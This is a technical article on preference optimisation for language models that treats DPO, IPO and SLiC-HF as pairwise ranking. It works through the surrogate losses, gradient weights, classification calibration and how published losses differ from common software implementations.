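# Preference optimisation as ranking, and the loss functions that follow from it

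## Preference pairs, scores and ranking errors

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training adjusts the language model to fit many such choices. Developers do this late in a chatbot's training, once the model can predict text and follow instructions. They use comparisons mainly because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer; Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as a proxy for that missing formula. The best-known method that trains directly on the comparisons is DPO (direct preference optimisation), and IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) are close relatives. One can describe all three as learning to rank: the model gives each response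 a score, and training should leave the preferred response with the higher one.

### Pairs and log-probabilities

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses: y_w, which the annotator preferred, and y_l, which the annotator rejected (w and l stand for win and lose). Such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023), because choosing between two answers takes less skill than writing an excellent one.

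In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) take y_w to be the majority's choice when several annotators judge the same pair. They add that the vast majority of datasets either use a single annotator or publish only the aggregate. Such a dataset records one verdict per pair, so if 73 people in a hundred would pick one response and 27 the other, it doesn't show how close the vote would have been. The preference probability, η, is the chance that an annotator prefers the first of two responses, and a label from one annotator is a single draw with that probability.

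A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token it computes a probability for everything that could come next. To get the probability of a whole response, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product shrinks very fast, so in practice everyone takes logarithms and adds:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

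Here π is the policy, the usual name for the model in training. A log-probability of −50 corresponds to a probability of about 2 in 10²², which is normal for a few sentences of text. Each extra token can only lower the sum, so longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities. At an average of −1.25 per token, 40 tokens give −50 and 48 tokens give −60. Chen and colleagues warn that this can count against the preferred response, which is usually the longer of the two. Dividing the log-probability by length removes the effect, but nobody has a clear way to sample text from length-normalised probabilities, so Chen and colleagues report results with and without normalisation.

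### An error count with no slope

A score is whatever number one ranks the responses by. The log-probability is an obvious choice, though not the only one. Writing s(x, y) for the score, the signed score difference is

u = s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l),

which is positive when the pair is in the right order and negative when it is in the wrong one. The pairwise ranking error, or 0-1 ranking loss, is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Each pair contributes 1 if u is negative and 0 if u is positive, and one takes the average.

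Neural networks can't be trained to minimise this error directly, because gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss to update the parameters, and the derivative of this error is zero everywhere except at u = 0, where it is undefined. Plotted against u, the error on one pair is a step, equal to 1 when u is negative and 0 when u is positive. If a small change in the parameters would move a pair from u = −6 to u = −5.9, the pair would be closer to the correct order, but its error would still be 1. Gradient descent would therefore leave the parameters unchanged.

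Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, explicitly treat preference learning for language models as pairwise ranking and call direct minimisation of this step loss intractable. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, derive the same loss from binary classification, where the input is a pair of responses, the label records which one won, and the prediction is the sign of the score difference. Both papers replace the step with a surrogate loss Φ(u), a continuous function that falls as u rises through zero and so gives the optimiser a slope. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a theorem about the exact step loss but uses a surrogate in its practical implementation.

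### Ranking before language models

Researchers in search and information retrieval had met the same obstacle long before anyone trained a chatbot. *Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 1999) studies how to learn from statements that one item should rank ahead of another. In its example, an email user looks at a list of new messages and opens the third one first. The third message is not necessarily urgent, and nobody could put a number on its urgency, but it probably belonged at the top of the list. The paper's loss is the probability that the ranker disagrees with a randomly chosen piece of feedback. For a ranker that always places one item of a pair ahead of the other, this is the pairwise ranking error.

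"Learning to Order Things" presents a method that first learns a function that takes two items and returns a degree of confidence that one should precede the other. It does not score each item from the start. The method then looks for the ordering that best agrees with these pairwise preferences. Finding the best ordering is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known, and the paper uses a greedy approximation instead.

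In 2002, Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* took preference pairs from the logs of a search engine. If a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7, the user has presumably read down the list and skipped the results in between, so result 3 should rank above result 2, and result 7 above results 2, 4, 5 and 6. Joachims trained a ranking support vector machine on these pairs, which scores each document by a weighted sum of its features. Finding the weights that misorder the fewest pairs is NP-hard, so the method minimises an upper bound on the number of misordered pairs. The preferred document in each pair has to outscore the other by a fixed margin, and any shortfall adds to the loss. After a couple of hundred training examples, the learned ranking did better than Google's for the group of users in the experiment.

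RankNet, which Burges, Shaked and colleagues built at Microsoft and described in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005), is closer still to present practice. It is a neural network that takes in one document at a time and outputs one number, because running a network on every pair of documents would have been too slow for many applications. The training loss depends only on the difference between two outputs, so adding a constant to both doesn't change the loss. When the label on a pair is certain, this is the same logistic loss that developers now use to fit reward models and that DPO applies to a language model. Burges and colleagues tested RankNet on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with up to 1,000 documents for each. Pairwise ranking also reached language processing early: Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, quotes a 2011 proposal by Collobert and Weston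 to train on it instead of cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting words.

### Rewards and the reference model

RankNet turns a difference of outputs into a probability, and the formula it uses for this has the same shape as a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y) and that the preference probability depends only on the difference between two rewards:

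η = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

A reward gap of 1 gives η = 0.73. Even a ranker that used the true rewards would therefore fail to match about 27% of the labels on such pairs, so zero ranking error on fresh data is usually impossible.

The model assumes that preferences combine in a fixed way. If annotators choose A over B with probability 0.6 and B over C with probability 0.6, the formula that Burges and colleagues derive implies that they choose A over C with probability 0.69. Real annotators may not behave this way. *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with Lambert's book, cautions that preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be intransitive when the material is complex. No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

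Preference training normally starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions. Throughout training, developers compare the model being trained, called the policy, with a fixed reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the policy close to the reference: a learned reward is accurate only on text like the text it was learned from, and an unrestrained policy can end up producing only a few high-reward answers.

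There are two ways to train a policy from the pairs. The two-stage route fits a reward model to the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the policy's expected reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The direct route, which Rafailov and colleagues took with DPO, skips the separate reward model and minimises a loss written in terms of the policy's probabilities.

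### Two ways to count a pair as correct

With a reference model, there are two natural scores for ranking responses, and they can order the same pair differently. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the dispreferred one −50. The log-probability gap is δ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). Under the reference, this gap is δ_ref = −10, which makes the dispreferred response about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one. Training then moves the log-probability of the preferred response to −58 and that of the dispreferred one to −52.

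| | Reference model | Policy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of y_w | −60 | −58 | +2 |
| Log-probability of y_l | −50 | −52 | −2 |
| Gap between them | −10 | −6 | +4 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Each response's score is log π(y|x), and δ is the preferred response's score minus the dispreferred response's. This pair has δ = −6, so the policy ranks it incorrectly, with the dispreferred response still about 400 times as likely as the preferred one.

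Relative accuracy is the share of pairs in which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's is higher under the policy than under the reference. Each response's score is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). In the example, the preferred response scores +2 and the dispreferred one −2, so the signed score difference is δ − δ_ref = 4 and the pair is correct. DPO multiplies this score by β, which is positive and so doesn't change the order. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows that this takes little computation. The code subtracts the reference's gap from the policy's gap and passes the result to the loss.

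The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the reference gap is +10 and the gap after training is +6, the pair is correct by ranking accuracy but wrong by relative accuracy.

The two measures are easy to confuse, partly because their names vary. Chen and colleagues call relative accuracy "reward accuracy", while Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call it "contextual preference accuracy". Descriptions of DPO add to the confusion. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that a DPO update raises the relative log-probability of preferred over dispreferred responses, which is what happens with the pair in the table. Chen and colleagues cite the same statement as the most prominent example of a method meant to produce high ranking accuracy, yet the model ranks this pair incorrectly.

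The measures also start from different baselines. When training begins, the policy is normally a copy of the reference, so its ranking accuracy is whatever the reference's was. Its relative score difference is exactly zero on every pair, and relative accuracy then depends entirely on how one treats ties. Wills and colleagues give half credit, which puts an untrained policy at 50%. Under the strict inequality that Chen and colleagues write down for reward accuracy, the same policy would score 0%. (Their own ranking accuracy counts a tie as correct, but two different responses hardly ever have exactly equal probabilities, so there the rule makes little difference.)

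Chen and colleagues favour ranking accuracy because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference. That is a good reason if the question is what the model will produce. Relative accuracy is the better test of whether minimising the DPO loss has worked, because the loss depends on the policy only through δ − δ_ref. Wills and colleagues adopt it for this reason, but note that a pair can pass this test even though both responses have become less likely. Neither group claims that its measure shows how good a model's answers are. The standard evaluation for that is the win rate, how often human or machine judges prefer the model's outputs to a baseline's.

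## Continuous losses that stand in for the ranking error

A surrogate loss turns each pair's signed score difference, u, into a penalty, whichever score one uses. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed the five functions below for sorting items into two classes, before preference training for language models existed. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO the squared loss and SLiC-HF the hinge. When Tang and colleagues matched classification losses to preference methods in early 2024, they found no existing method that used the exponential loss or the squared hinge.

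### Five curves and a step

| Loss | Φ(u) | u = −2 | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking error | 1 if u < 0, 0 if u > 0 | 1 | (tie) | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − u)² | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Logistic divided by log 2 | log(1 + e^(−u)) / log 2 | 3.07 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
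| Squared | (1 − u)² | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The 1 in the two hinge losses is the margin, and the 1 in the squared loss is a target. Both can take other values, written as m below.

If a loss never drops below the step, its average over the data is at least as large as the ranking error. An average hinge loss of 0.2, for example, means that at most 20% of the pairs are in the wrong order. The squared hinge, exponential and squared losses also bound the step from above. The plain logistic loss doesn't, because it equals log 2, about 0.69, at a tie and only reaches 1 at u = −0.54. A pair at u = −0.3 has a ranking error of 1 but a logistic loss of only 0.85. Dividing the logistic loss by log 2 raises its value at a tie to 1, which makes it an upper bound too. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, plot the logistic loss in this scaled form, and so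 do Tang and colleagues. The division doesn't move the minimum, so people leave it out in training.

The bound can be very loose. If the average logistic loss on a set of pairs is 0.35, dividing by log 2 gives 0.505, so the bound guarantees only that at most about half the pairs are misordered. The squared loss is even looser, since it is 4 both for a correctly ordered pair at u = 3 and for a misordered pair at u = −1.

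### How hard each loss pushes

Gradient descent responds to the slope of the loss. By the chain rule, the downhill direction for one pair is

−∇Φ(u) = w(u) · [∇s(x, y_w) − ∇s(x, y_l)], where w(u) = −Φ′(u).

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. It is the same for all five losses, which differ only in the gradient weight w(u).

| Loss | w(u) | u = −6 | u = −2 | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 3 |
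|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 if u < 1, 0 if u > 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (kink) | 0 |
| Squared hinge | 2·max(0, 1 − u) | 14 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^u) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | 403 | 7.39 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Squared | 2(1 − u) | 14 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant scales its whole row, so the useful comparisons are within a row. Compared with a tie, a pair at u = −6 gets the same weight under the hinge loss, twice the weight under the logistic, seven times under the squared and squared hinge losses, and about 400 times under the exponential. In a batch of 128 pairs with one at −6 and the rest tied, the exponential loss would put 76% of the total weight on that pair, and the logistic would put about 1.5% on it.

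Whether it helps to give bad errors a large weight depends on what caused them. In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the same five losses for training classifiers to score positive examples above negative ones, and they favour the squared hinge. It is the only one of the five whose weight is proportional to the shortfall and exactly zero once a pair clears the margin. With the plain hinge, if every pair in a batch falls short of the margin, the update is a simple average, so the worst errors have no extra influence.

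That argument fits preference data less well, because annotators disagree, whereas a classifier's labels usually record a fact about each example. If 73% of annotators prefer the first response and the model has learned to score it 3 points higher, the 27% who chose the other one each produce a pair at u = −3. A loss that concentrates on large errors will concentrate on these dissenting labels. Tang and colleagues also list the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^u)², which isn't convex but has a record of robustness to outliers. Its weight peaks at u = −0.69 and then shrinks towards zero as the error gets worse, so a badly misranked pair has almost no effect.

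Near a tie the losses are much more alike. This matters because under the relative score every pair starts training at exactly u = 0. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around that point:

Φ(u) ≈ Φ(0) + Φ′(0)·u + ½Φ″(0)·u².

This is a parabola with its minimum at u = −Φ′(0)/Φ″(0), which is 1 for the squared, squared hinge and exponential losses and 2 for the logistic loss. So while the score differences are small, logistic training behaves like squared-loss training with a target of 2. The hinge loss is a straight line around zero, so it has no such target until u reaches the margin.

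The losses differ in how they treat pairs that are already well ordered. Under the logistic and exponential losses, the weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so the score difference keeps growing, more and more slowly. If u moved at a speed equal to its logistic weight, it would take about 150 units of time to climb from 0 to 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. Under the two hinge losses, the gradient is zero once a pair passes the margin. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with a hinge on the difference in average log-probability per token, with a margin of 0.4. At step 200 of 467, 48% of the pairs had passed the margin and contributed no gradient, and by step 400 the share was 58%. A pair regains its full weight if updates on other pairs move it back below the margin.

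The squared loss pulls a pair back once it has passed its target. At u = 3 the weight is −4, so the update lowers the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, with twice the force that pushes a tied pair forward. This doesn't improve the ranking, but it limits how far the scores move. When the scores are relative to a reference model, that limit keeps the policy near the reference. Tang and colleagues accordingly describe the hinge losses and the squared loss as regularising more strongly than the logistic loss at the same β.

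### Where a disputed pair comes to rest

The weights also determine what each loss makes of disagreement. Suppose a great many annotators judge the same two responses, and a share η of them prefer the first. Write v = s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂). Whenever an annotator picks the first response, u = v; otherwise u = −v. The average loss is

C(v) = ηΦ(v) + (1 − η)Φ(−v),

and at its lowest point the two groups of labels push equally hard in opposite directions:

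η·w(v) = (1 − η)·w(−v).

The v that satisfies this is the population minimiser, the score difference that training would reach with unlimited labels if this pair's scores could vary freely.

For the logistic loss, w(−v)/w(v) = (1 + e^v)/(1 + e^(−v)) = e^v. Setting this equal to η/(1 − η) gives v = log(η/(1 − η)), the log-odds of the preference. For the exponential loss the same ratio is e^(2v), so v is half the log-odds.

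For the squared loss with target m, the condition is η(m − v) = (1 − η)(m + v), which gives v = (2η − 1)m. The squared hinge with margin m gives the same answer, because when v lies between −m and m, both groups of labels fall short of the margin and the two losses are equal.

The hinge works differently because its weight is constant up to the margin, so the two sides can't balance at an intermediate point. When η > ½ and v is between −m and m, every label has weight 1. The majority's total upward force, η, exceeds the minority's downward force, 1 − η, so v rises. Once v passes m, the majority's labels have zero weight while the minority's still have weight 1, which moves v back down. The minimum is therefore at v = m, or at v = −m when η < ½. At η = ½, every value between −m and m is equally good.

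| Loss | Minimiser | η = 0.8 | η = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | 1.39 | 6.91 |
| Exponential | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.69 | 3.45 |
| Squared, squared hinge | (2η − 1)m | 0.6m | 0.998m |
| Hinge | +m if η > ½, −m if η < ½ | m | m |

The hinge keeps only the direction of a preference, so majorities of 51% and 99.9% both give a score difference v of m. The other four losses also keep its strength, because η can be recovered from v as σ(v) for the logistic, σ(2v) for the exponential, and (1 + v/m)/2 for the two squared losses. The squared losses barely separate strong preferences from very strong ones, whereas the logistic score difference grows without limit as η approaches 1. Moving from η = 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the logistic score difference and less than 0.002m to the squared one.

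Wills and colleagues show that any v with the same sign as 2η − 1 minimises the ranking error, so the size of v always comes from the surrogate.

"Strength" here also doesn't mean the difference in reward, because the logistic score difference can be read that way only under the Bradley-Terry model. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* warns that assuming the wrong formula biases the inferred rewards. If annotators' choices instead followed the cumulative normal curve, reward gaps of 1 and 2 would give preference probabilities of 0.841 and 0.977. The corresponding log-odds are 1.67 and 3.76, so the second gap would look 2.25 times as large as the first, when it is actually twice as large. *Cal-DPO* (2024) lists not needing the Bradley-Terry model as a potential advantage of the hinge and squared losses. The logistic loss doesn't need the model on a single pair either, since the derivation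 above uses only η. The assumption starts to matter when one set of scores has to account for many pairs.

Strength is also hard to recover in practice because most datasets hold a single verdict for each pair, which makes the observed share 1. The logistic and exponential losses then have no finite minimiser, and the score difference grows without bound. The squared loss is minimised at a difference of m, and either hinge loss at any difference of m or more. Tang and colleagues note that the paper introducing IPO treats this unbounded growth as a failure of DPO. They think it is less of a problem than it looks, because real preferences are almost never unanimous. A model that can't memorise every pair will be trained on similar pairs with opposite labels, which limit how far apart the scores grow.

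### Classification calibration

All five minimisers have the right sign, and this isn't a coincidence. Bartlett and colleagues studied which surrogates have the property in general. They call a loss classification-calibrated if getting the sign wrong always costs something: for every η other than ½, the best average loss one can reach with v on the wrong side of zero, or exactly at zero, is strictly worse than the best one can reach overall. In symbols,

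inf { C(v) : v(2η − 1) ≤ 0 } > inf { C(v) : any v }.

A convex loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its derivative there is negative.

One half of the proof follows from differentiating C at zero, which gives C′(0) = (2η − 1)Φ′(0). If most annotators prefer the first response, 2η − 1 is positive, so when Φ′(0) < 0 the average loss is decreasing at v = 0. A small positive v therefore gives a lower loss than a tie. Since C is convex, every negative v gives a higher loss than a tie, so the minimum must be at a positive v. The slope Φ′(0) is −½ for the logistic loss, −1 for the hinge and exponential losses, and −2 for the squared and squared hinge losses, so all five satisfy Φ′(0) < 0. The squared loss qualifies even though it rises again beyond its target, because only the slope at a tie matters.

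Bartlett and colleagues give an example of a loss that fails because it is not differentiable at zero. Their function is e^(−2u) for u ≤ 0 and e^(−u) for u > 0. It is convex and decreasing everywhere, but its slope at zero is −2 on the left and −1 on the right. If 60% of annotators prefer the first response, moving v slightly above zero reduces the majority's contribution to the expected loss at a rate of 0.6 × 1 but increases the minority's at a rate of 0.4 × 2. Moving v below zero reduces the minority's contribution at a rate of 0.4 × 1 but increases the majority's at a rate of 0.6 × 2. The expected loss is therefore smallest at a tie, and the same is true for any majority smaller than two thirds.

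Calibration also limits how much ranking error can remain when the surrogate loss is close to its minimum. With margins and targets of 1, an average hinge loss within 0.01 of its minimum keeps the ranking error within 0.01 of its own minimum. The same gap in the surrogate loss keeps the ranking error within 0.1 of its minimum for the squared and squared hinge losses, and within 0.14 for the exponential loss. These guarantees assume that training can choose v separately for every pair, and Mohri and Zhong object that they don't carry over to restricted families of models such as neural networks.

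### The ReLU as a convex envelope

Wu and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces the logistic loss with a ReLU, the function max(0, z). They prove that the ReLU is the convex envelope of the ranking error, meaning the highest convex curve that never rises above the error's step function. The logistic loss is not the envelope because it is positive for correctly ordered pairs, where the ranking error is zero. They conclude from their proof that the ReLU loss has the same optimal solutions as the ranking error. They describe RePO as robust to poor local minima and attribute this to the shared solutions.

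The theorem holds on a bounded interval. If u is confined to [−a, b], with a and b positive, the envelope is

(1/a)·max(0, −u).

The convex envelope of the step falls in a straight line from 1 at u = −a to 0 at u = 0, and stays at 0 for larger u. Any convex curve below the step must lie on or under that line, because its height is at most 1 at one end and at most 0 at the other. The slope depends only on a. A pair at u = −2 has a loss of 0.2 when a = 10 and 0.02 when a = 100. If u can take any real value, the envelope is zero everywhere, so there is nothing to minimise.

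The theorem gives little guidance for training. The envelope approaches the step from below, so a small loss doesn't imply a small error. If every pair had u = −0.01 and a were 10, the average loss would be 0.001 and the ranking error 100%. The envelope also has a kink at zero, so it fails the calibration test. When annotators disagree at all, the average of max(0, −u) over their labels is (1 − η)v for positive v and η|v| for negative v. This is smallest at v = 0, so even a pair with η = 0.999 would end in a tie.

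This is compatible with the claim about shared optimal solutions only because the step function in the theorem assigns zero loss to a tie. A model that gave every response the same score would therefore have no ranking errors, and it would also minimise the envelope. If a tie counts as an error, or as half of one, the equivalence fails as soon as labels conflict. The point about local minima is doubtful for another reason. The loss is convex in u, but u is a highly nonlinear function of the neural network's parameters, so the loss need not be convex in those parameters.

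RePO minimises max(0, γ − u), where u is the difference in average log-probability per token and γ is a margin between 0 and 1. This loss differs from the envelope in the theorem. For any positive γ, it is a calibrated hinge loss with slope −1 at a tie. The margin therefore matters in a way that the envelope argument leaves out, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that their results depended heavily on γ.

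Comparing their gradients is more informative about training. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, applies the logistic loss to the same per-token difference, u, and its gradient weight is σ(β(γ − u)) times a constant factor β. As β grows, the sigmoid approaches 1 for every pair below the margin γ and 0 for every pair above it, which is exactly the hinge's weight. At the settings Wu and colleagues used for SimPO on one of their models, β = 10 and γ = 0.4, a pair at u = 0.2 has a sigmoid weight of 0.88 and a pair at 0.6 has 0.12. A logistic loss with a large enough β therefore behaves much like a hinge, so one needs to know the scale of the scores as well as the type of loss to tell how it treats a pair.

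## How DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF fit the ranking form

Turning a surrogate into a training method also requires choosing a score. DPO's score is β times the log-probability relative to the reference model. The DPO paper derives both this score and the logistic loss from an argument about reinforcement learning, but choosing them directly, as for any ranking problem, gives the same formula. IPO and SLiC-HF make other choices within the same form.

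### DPO derived from a reward

Start from the second stage of the two-stage route, and suppose one already knew the reward r(x, y). Rafailov and colleagues look for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses that the policy itself generates. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, so β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

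This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check that no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*.

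Suppose only three responses are possible, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which reverses the reference's order. At β = 10, it gives them 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, which preserves the order.

For real text nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10¹⁸⁸ responses of 40 tokens alone. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Writing Δr for r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), what remains is Δr = β(δ* − δ_ref), or

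δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β.

The optimal log-probability gap is the reference's gap, δ_ref, plus the reward difference divided by β. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of annotators prefer y_w. With that difference and δ_ref = −10, the optimal gap is −8 at β = 0.5 and 0 at β = 0.1, where the best policy makes the two responses equally likely.

The last step removes the reward altogether. Under the Bradley-Terry model an annotator prefers y_w with probability σ(Δr). DPO replaces Δr with β(δ − δ_ref), where δ now belongs to the policy in training, and maximises the probability of the observed labels. The loss on one pair is

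−log σ(β(δ − δ_ref)) = log(1 + e^(−β(δ − δ_ref))).

If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can represent the optimum, the two-stage route and DPO share the optimum δ*. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) loses no generality. Two rewards that differ only by a term depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Every such family of rewards contains one of this form, so DPO can represent everything about the reward that can be inferred from the labels.

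Rafailov and colleagues also tried the update without the factor σ(−β(δ − δ_ref)) that weights each pair, and found that the language model could degenerate and produce poor text. Dropping the weight replaces the logistic curve with the straight line Φ(u) = −u, which has no minimum, so every pair keeps affecting the update at full strength however well the policy already orders it.

### The same loss from the ranking side

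The DPO loss can be derived without a reward, by aiming for a low pairwise ranking error under the relative score. If each response has the score β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)), then u = β(δ − δ_ref), and replacing the step with the logistic loss gives exactly the DPO loss. This derivation uses no reinforcement learning, KL penalty or model of the annotator. Nathan Kallus also observes in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that replacing the 0-1 loss with a logistic surrogate gives DPO's objective.

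The ranking argument is shorter because it takes the score as given. It doesn't explain why to divide by the reference's probability, and it treats β only as a scale factor. The reward argument explains both the division and β, as well as what the policy at the loss's minimum is good for, but it depends on reaching that minimum.

Tang and colleagues prove a version of the reward argument for surrogates in general, not only the logistic loss. If a reward model is fitted by minimising a surrogate Φ over reward differences, the optimal KL-penalised policy for that reward is also the global minimiser of Φ(β(δ − δ_ref)). This follows from the cancellation above, which doesn't depend on the shape of Φ. The choice of Φ does change the reward for which the policy is optimal. With the logistic loss and Bradley-Terry labels, it is the true reward up to a constant.

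### IPO: a bounded reward and a squared loss

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object to turning preference probabilities into rewards at all. Their general objective, ΨPO, works on the probabilities directly. It maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′. The policy generates y, and y′ comes from μ, the source of the responses in the dataset. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. (Azar and colleagues write τ for β.)

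If Ψ is the log-odds function and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) = r(y) − r(y′). Averaged over y′, this is r(y) minus a constant, so the objective is the one DPO started from. If all the labels for a pair agree, as they must when there is only one, the log-odds are infinite, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response y′ zero probability whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues think this affects DPO more than the two-stage route, which trains a separate reward model, because reward models underfit in practice and so keep the rewards finite.

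IPO takes Ψ to be the identity. The reward of a response is then its average probability of beating a response drawn from μ, which always lies between 0 and 1. The closed form above still applies, and it gives

δ* − δ_ref = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/β,

where δ* is the optimal gap between y and y′. The right-hand side can never exceed 1/β. IPO trains the policy by squaring the difference between the two sides. Nobody observes the average win probabilities, but Azar and colleagues show that one can replace the bracket with a single label, 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost, without moving the minimum. Write h = δ − δ_ref for a pair with the winner placed first. Counting the pair once in each order gives ½[(h − 1/β)² + h²], which equals the following up to a constant:

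(δ − δ_ref − 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO trains the policy to raise the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and no further. Multiplying the loss by 4β² turns it into (2β(δ − δ_ref) − 1)², the squared loss with a target of 1. Tang and colleagues write β in place of 2β, so their β is twice the IPO paper's.

The IPO loss is quadratic in the logits (the unnormalised log-probabilities), and Azar and colleagues use this to prove that it has a single minimum. The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses and that the dataset covers the same responses as the reference model. It does not assume a Bradley-Terry model, so it also applies to cyclic preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6, and the dataset draws on the three equally. Every response then has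 an average win probability of one half, so IPO's optimum is the reference model.

### SLiC-HF with and without a reference model

SLiC-HF reached the ranking form without any derivation from a reward. The original SLiC method ranked a model's own outputs by their similarity to a reference text and trained the model to make the better ones likelier. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity with human preference. Their loss is

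max(0, m − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_t|x).

The first term is a hinge on the raw log-probability gap δ, with margin m. SLiC-HF sets m to 1 in its experiments, so the preferred response has to become at least e times as likely as the other one to bring this term to zero. The second term is ordinary supervised training on a target text y_t, either a human-written answer or the best of the model's own candidates. It keeps the policy close to the supervised model it started from, as the KL penalty does in reinforcement learning, but doesn't require a second copy of the weights. This term depends on the probability of one text rather than on a difference, so it isn't a ranking loss.

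Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of getting pairs, on summaries of Reddit posts. The first used 64,000 existing human comparisons. The second sampled eight summaries from the supervised model and ran a knockout tournament among them, using a ranking model to pick the winners. With the human comparisons, the ranking loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. They suspect this was because other models had written the summaries being compared. Training on the model's own candidates converged reliably. When scored by the ranking model, the summaries beat human-written ones 83% of the time with the first method and up to 86% with the second, against 45% for the supervised model alone. The 86% figure is slightly inflated because the same ranking model had picked the training pairs.

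What most software offers under this name is a different loss. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which describes a widely used library for preference training, lists a "hinge" option that applies SLiC's loss to the likelihood relative to the reference model. It credits this version to a later method, RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimisation). PyTorch has an RSO loss too, and describes it as the support-vector-machine counterpart of DPO. The code that the chip maker Cerebras publishes makes the change easy to see: it applies every loss to δ − δ_ref, and its hinge is

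max(0, 1 − β(δ − δ_ref)).

The supervised term is gone. Tang and colleagues and *Cal-DPO* write SLiC in this relative form as well.

The two versions can treat the same pair very differently. If the reference gap is +10, the ranking loss in SLiC-HF as published starts at zero, because the gap already exceeds 1. The software version at β = 0.1 starts with a loss of 1, which falls to zero only when the gap reaches 20. If the reference gap is −10, the published ranking loss reaches zero at a gap of 1 and the software version at a gap of 0. The Cerebras code has a switch that sets the reference gap to zero. This restores the published ranking term, with a margin of 1/β, but not the supervised term.

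### The GPO family

Once the score is fixed, DPO, IPO and the software version of SLiC differ only in the curve. Tang and colleagues call the whole family generalised preference optimisation, or GPO:

E[f(β(δ − δ_ref))], with f convex and f′(0) < 0.

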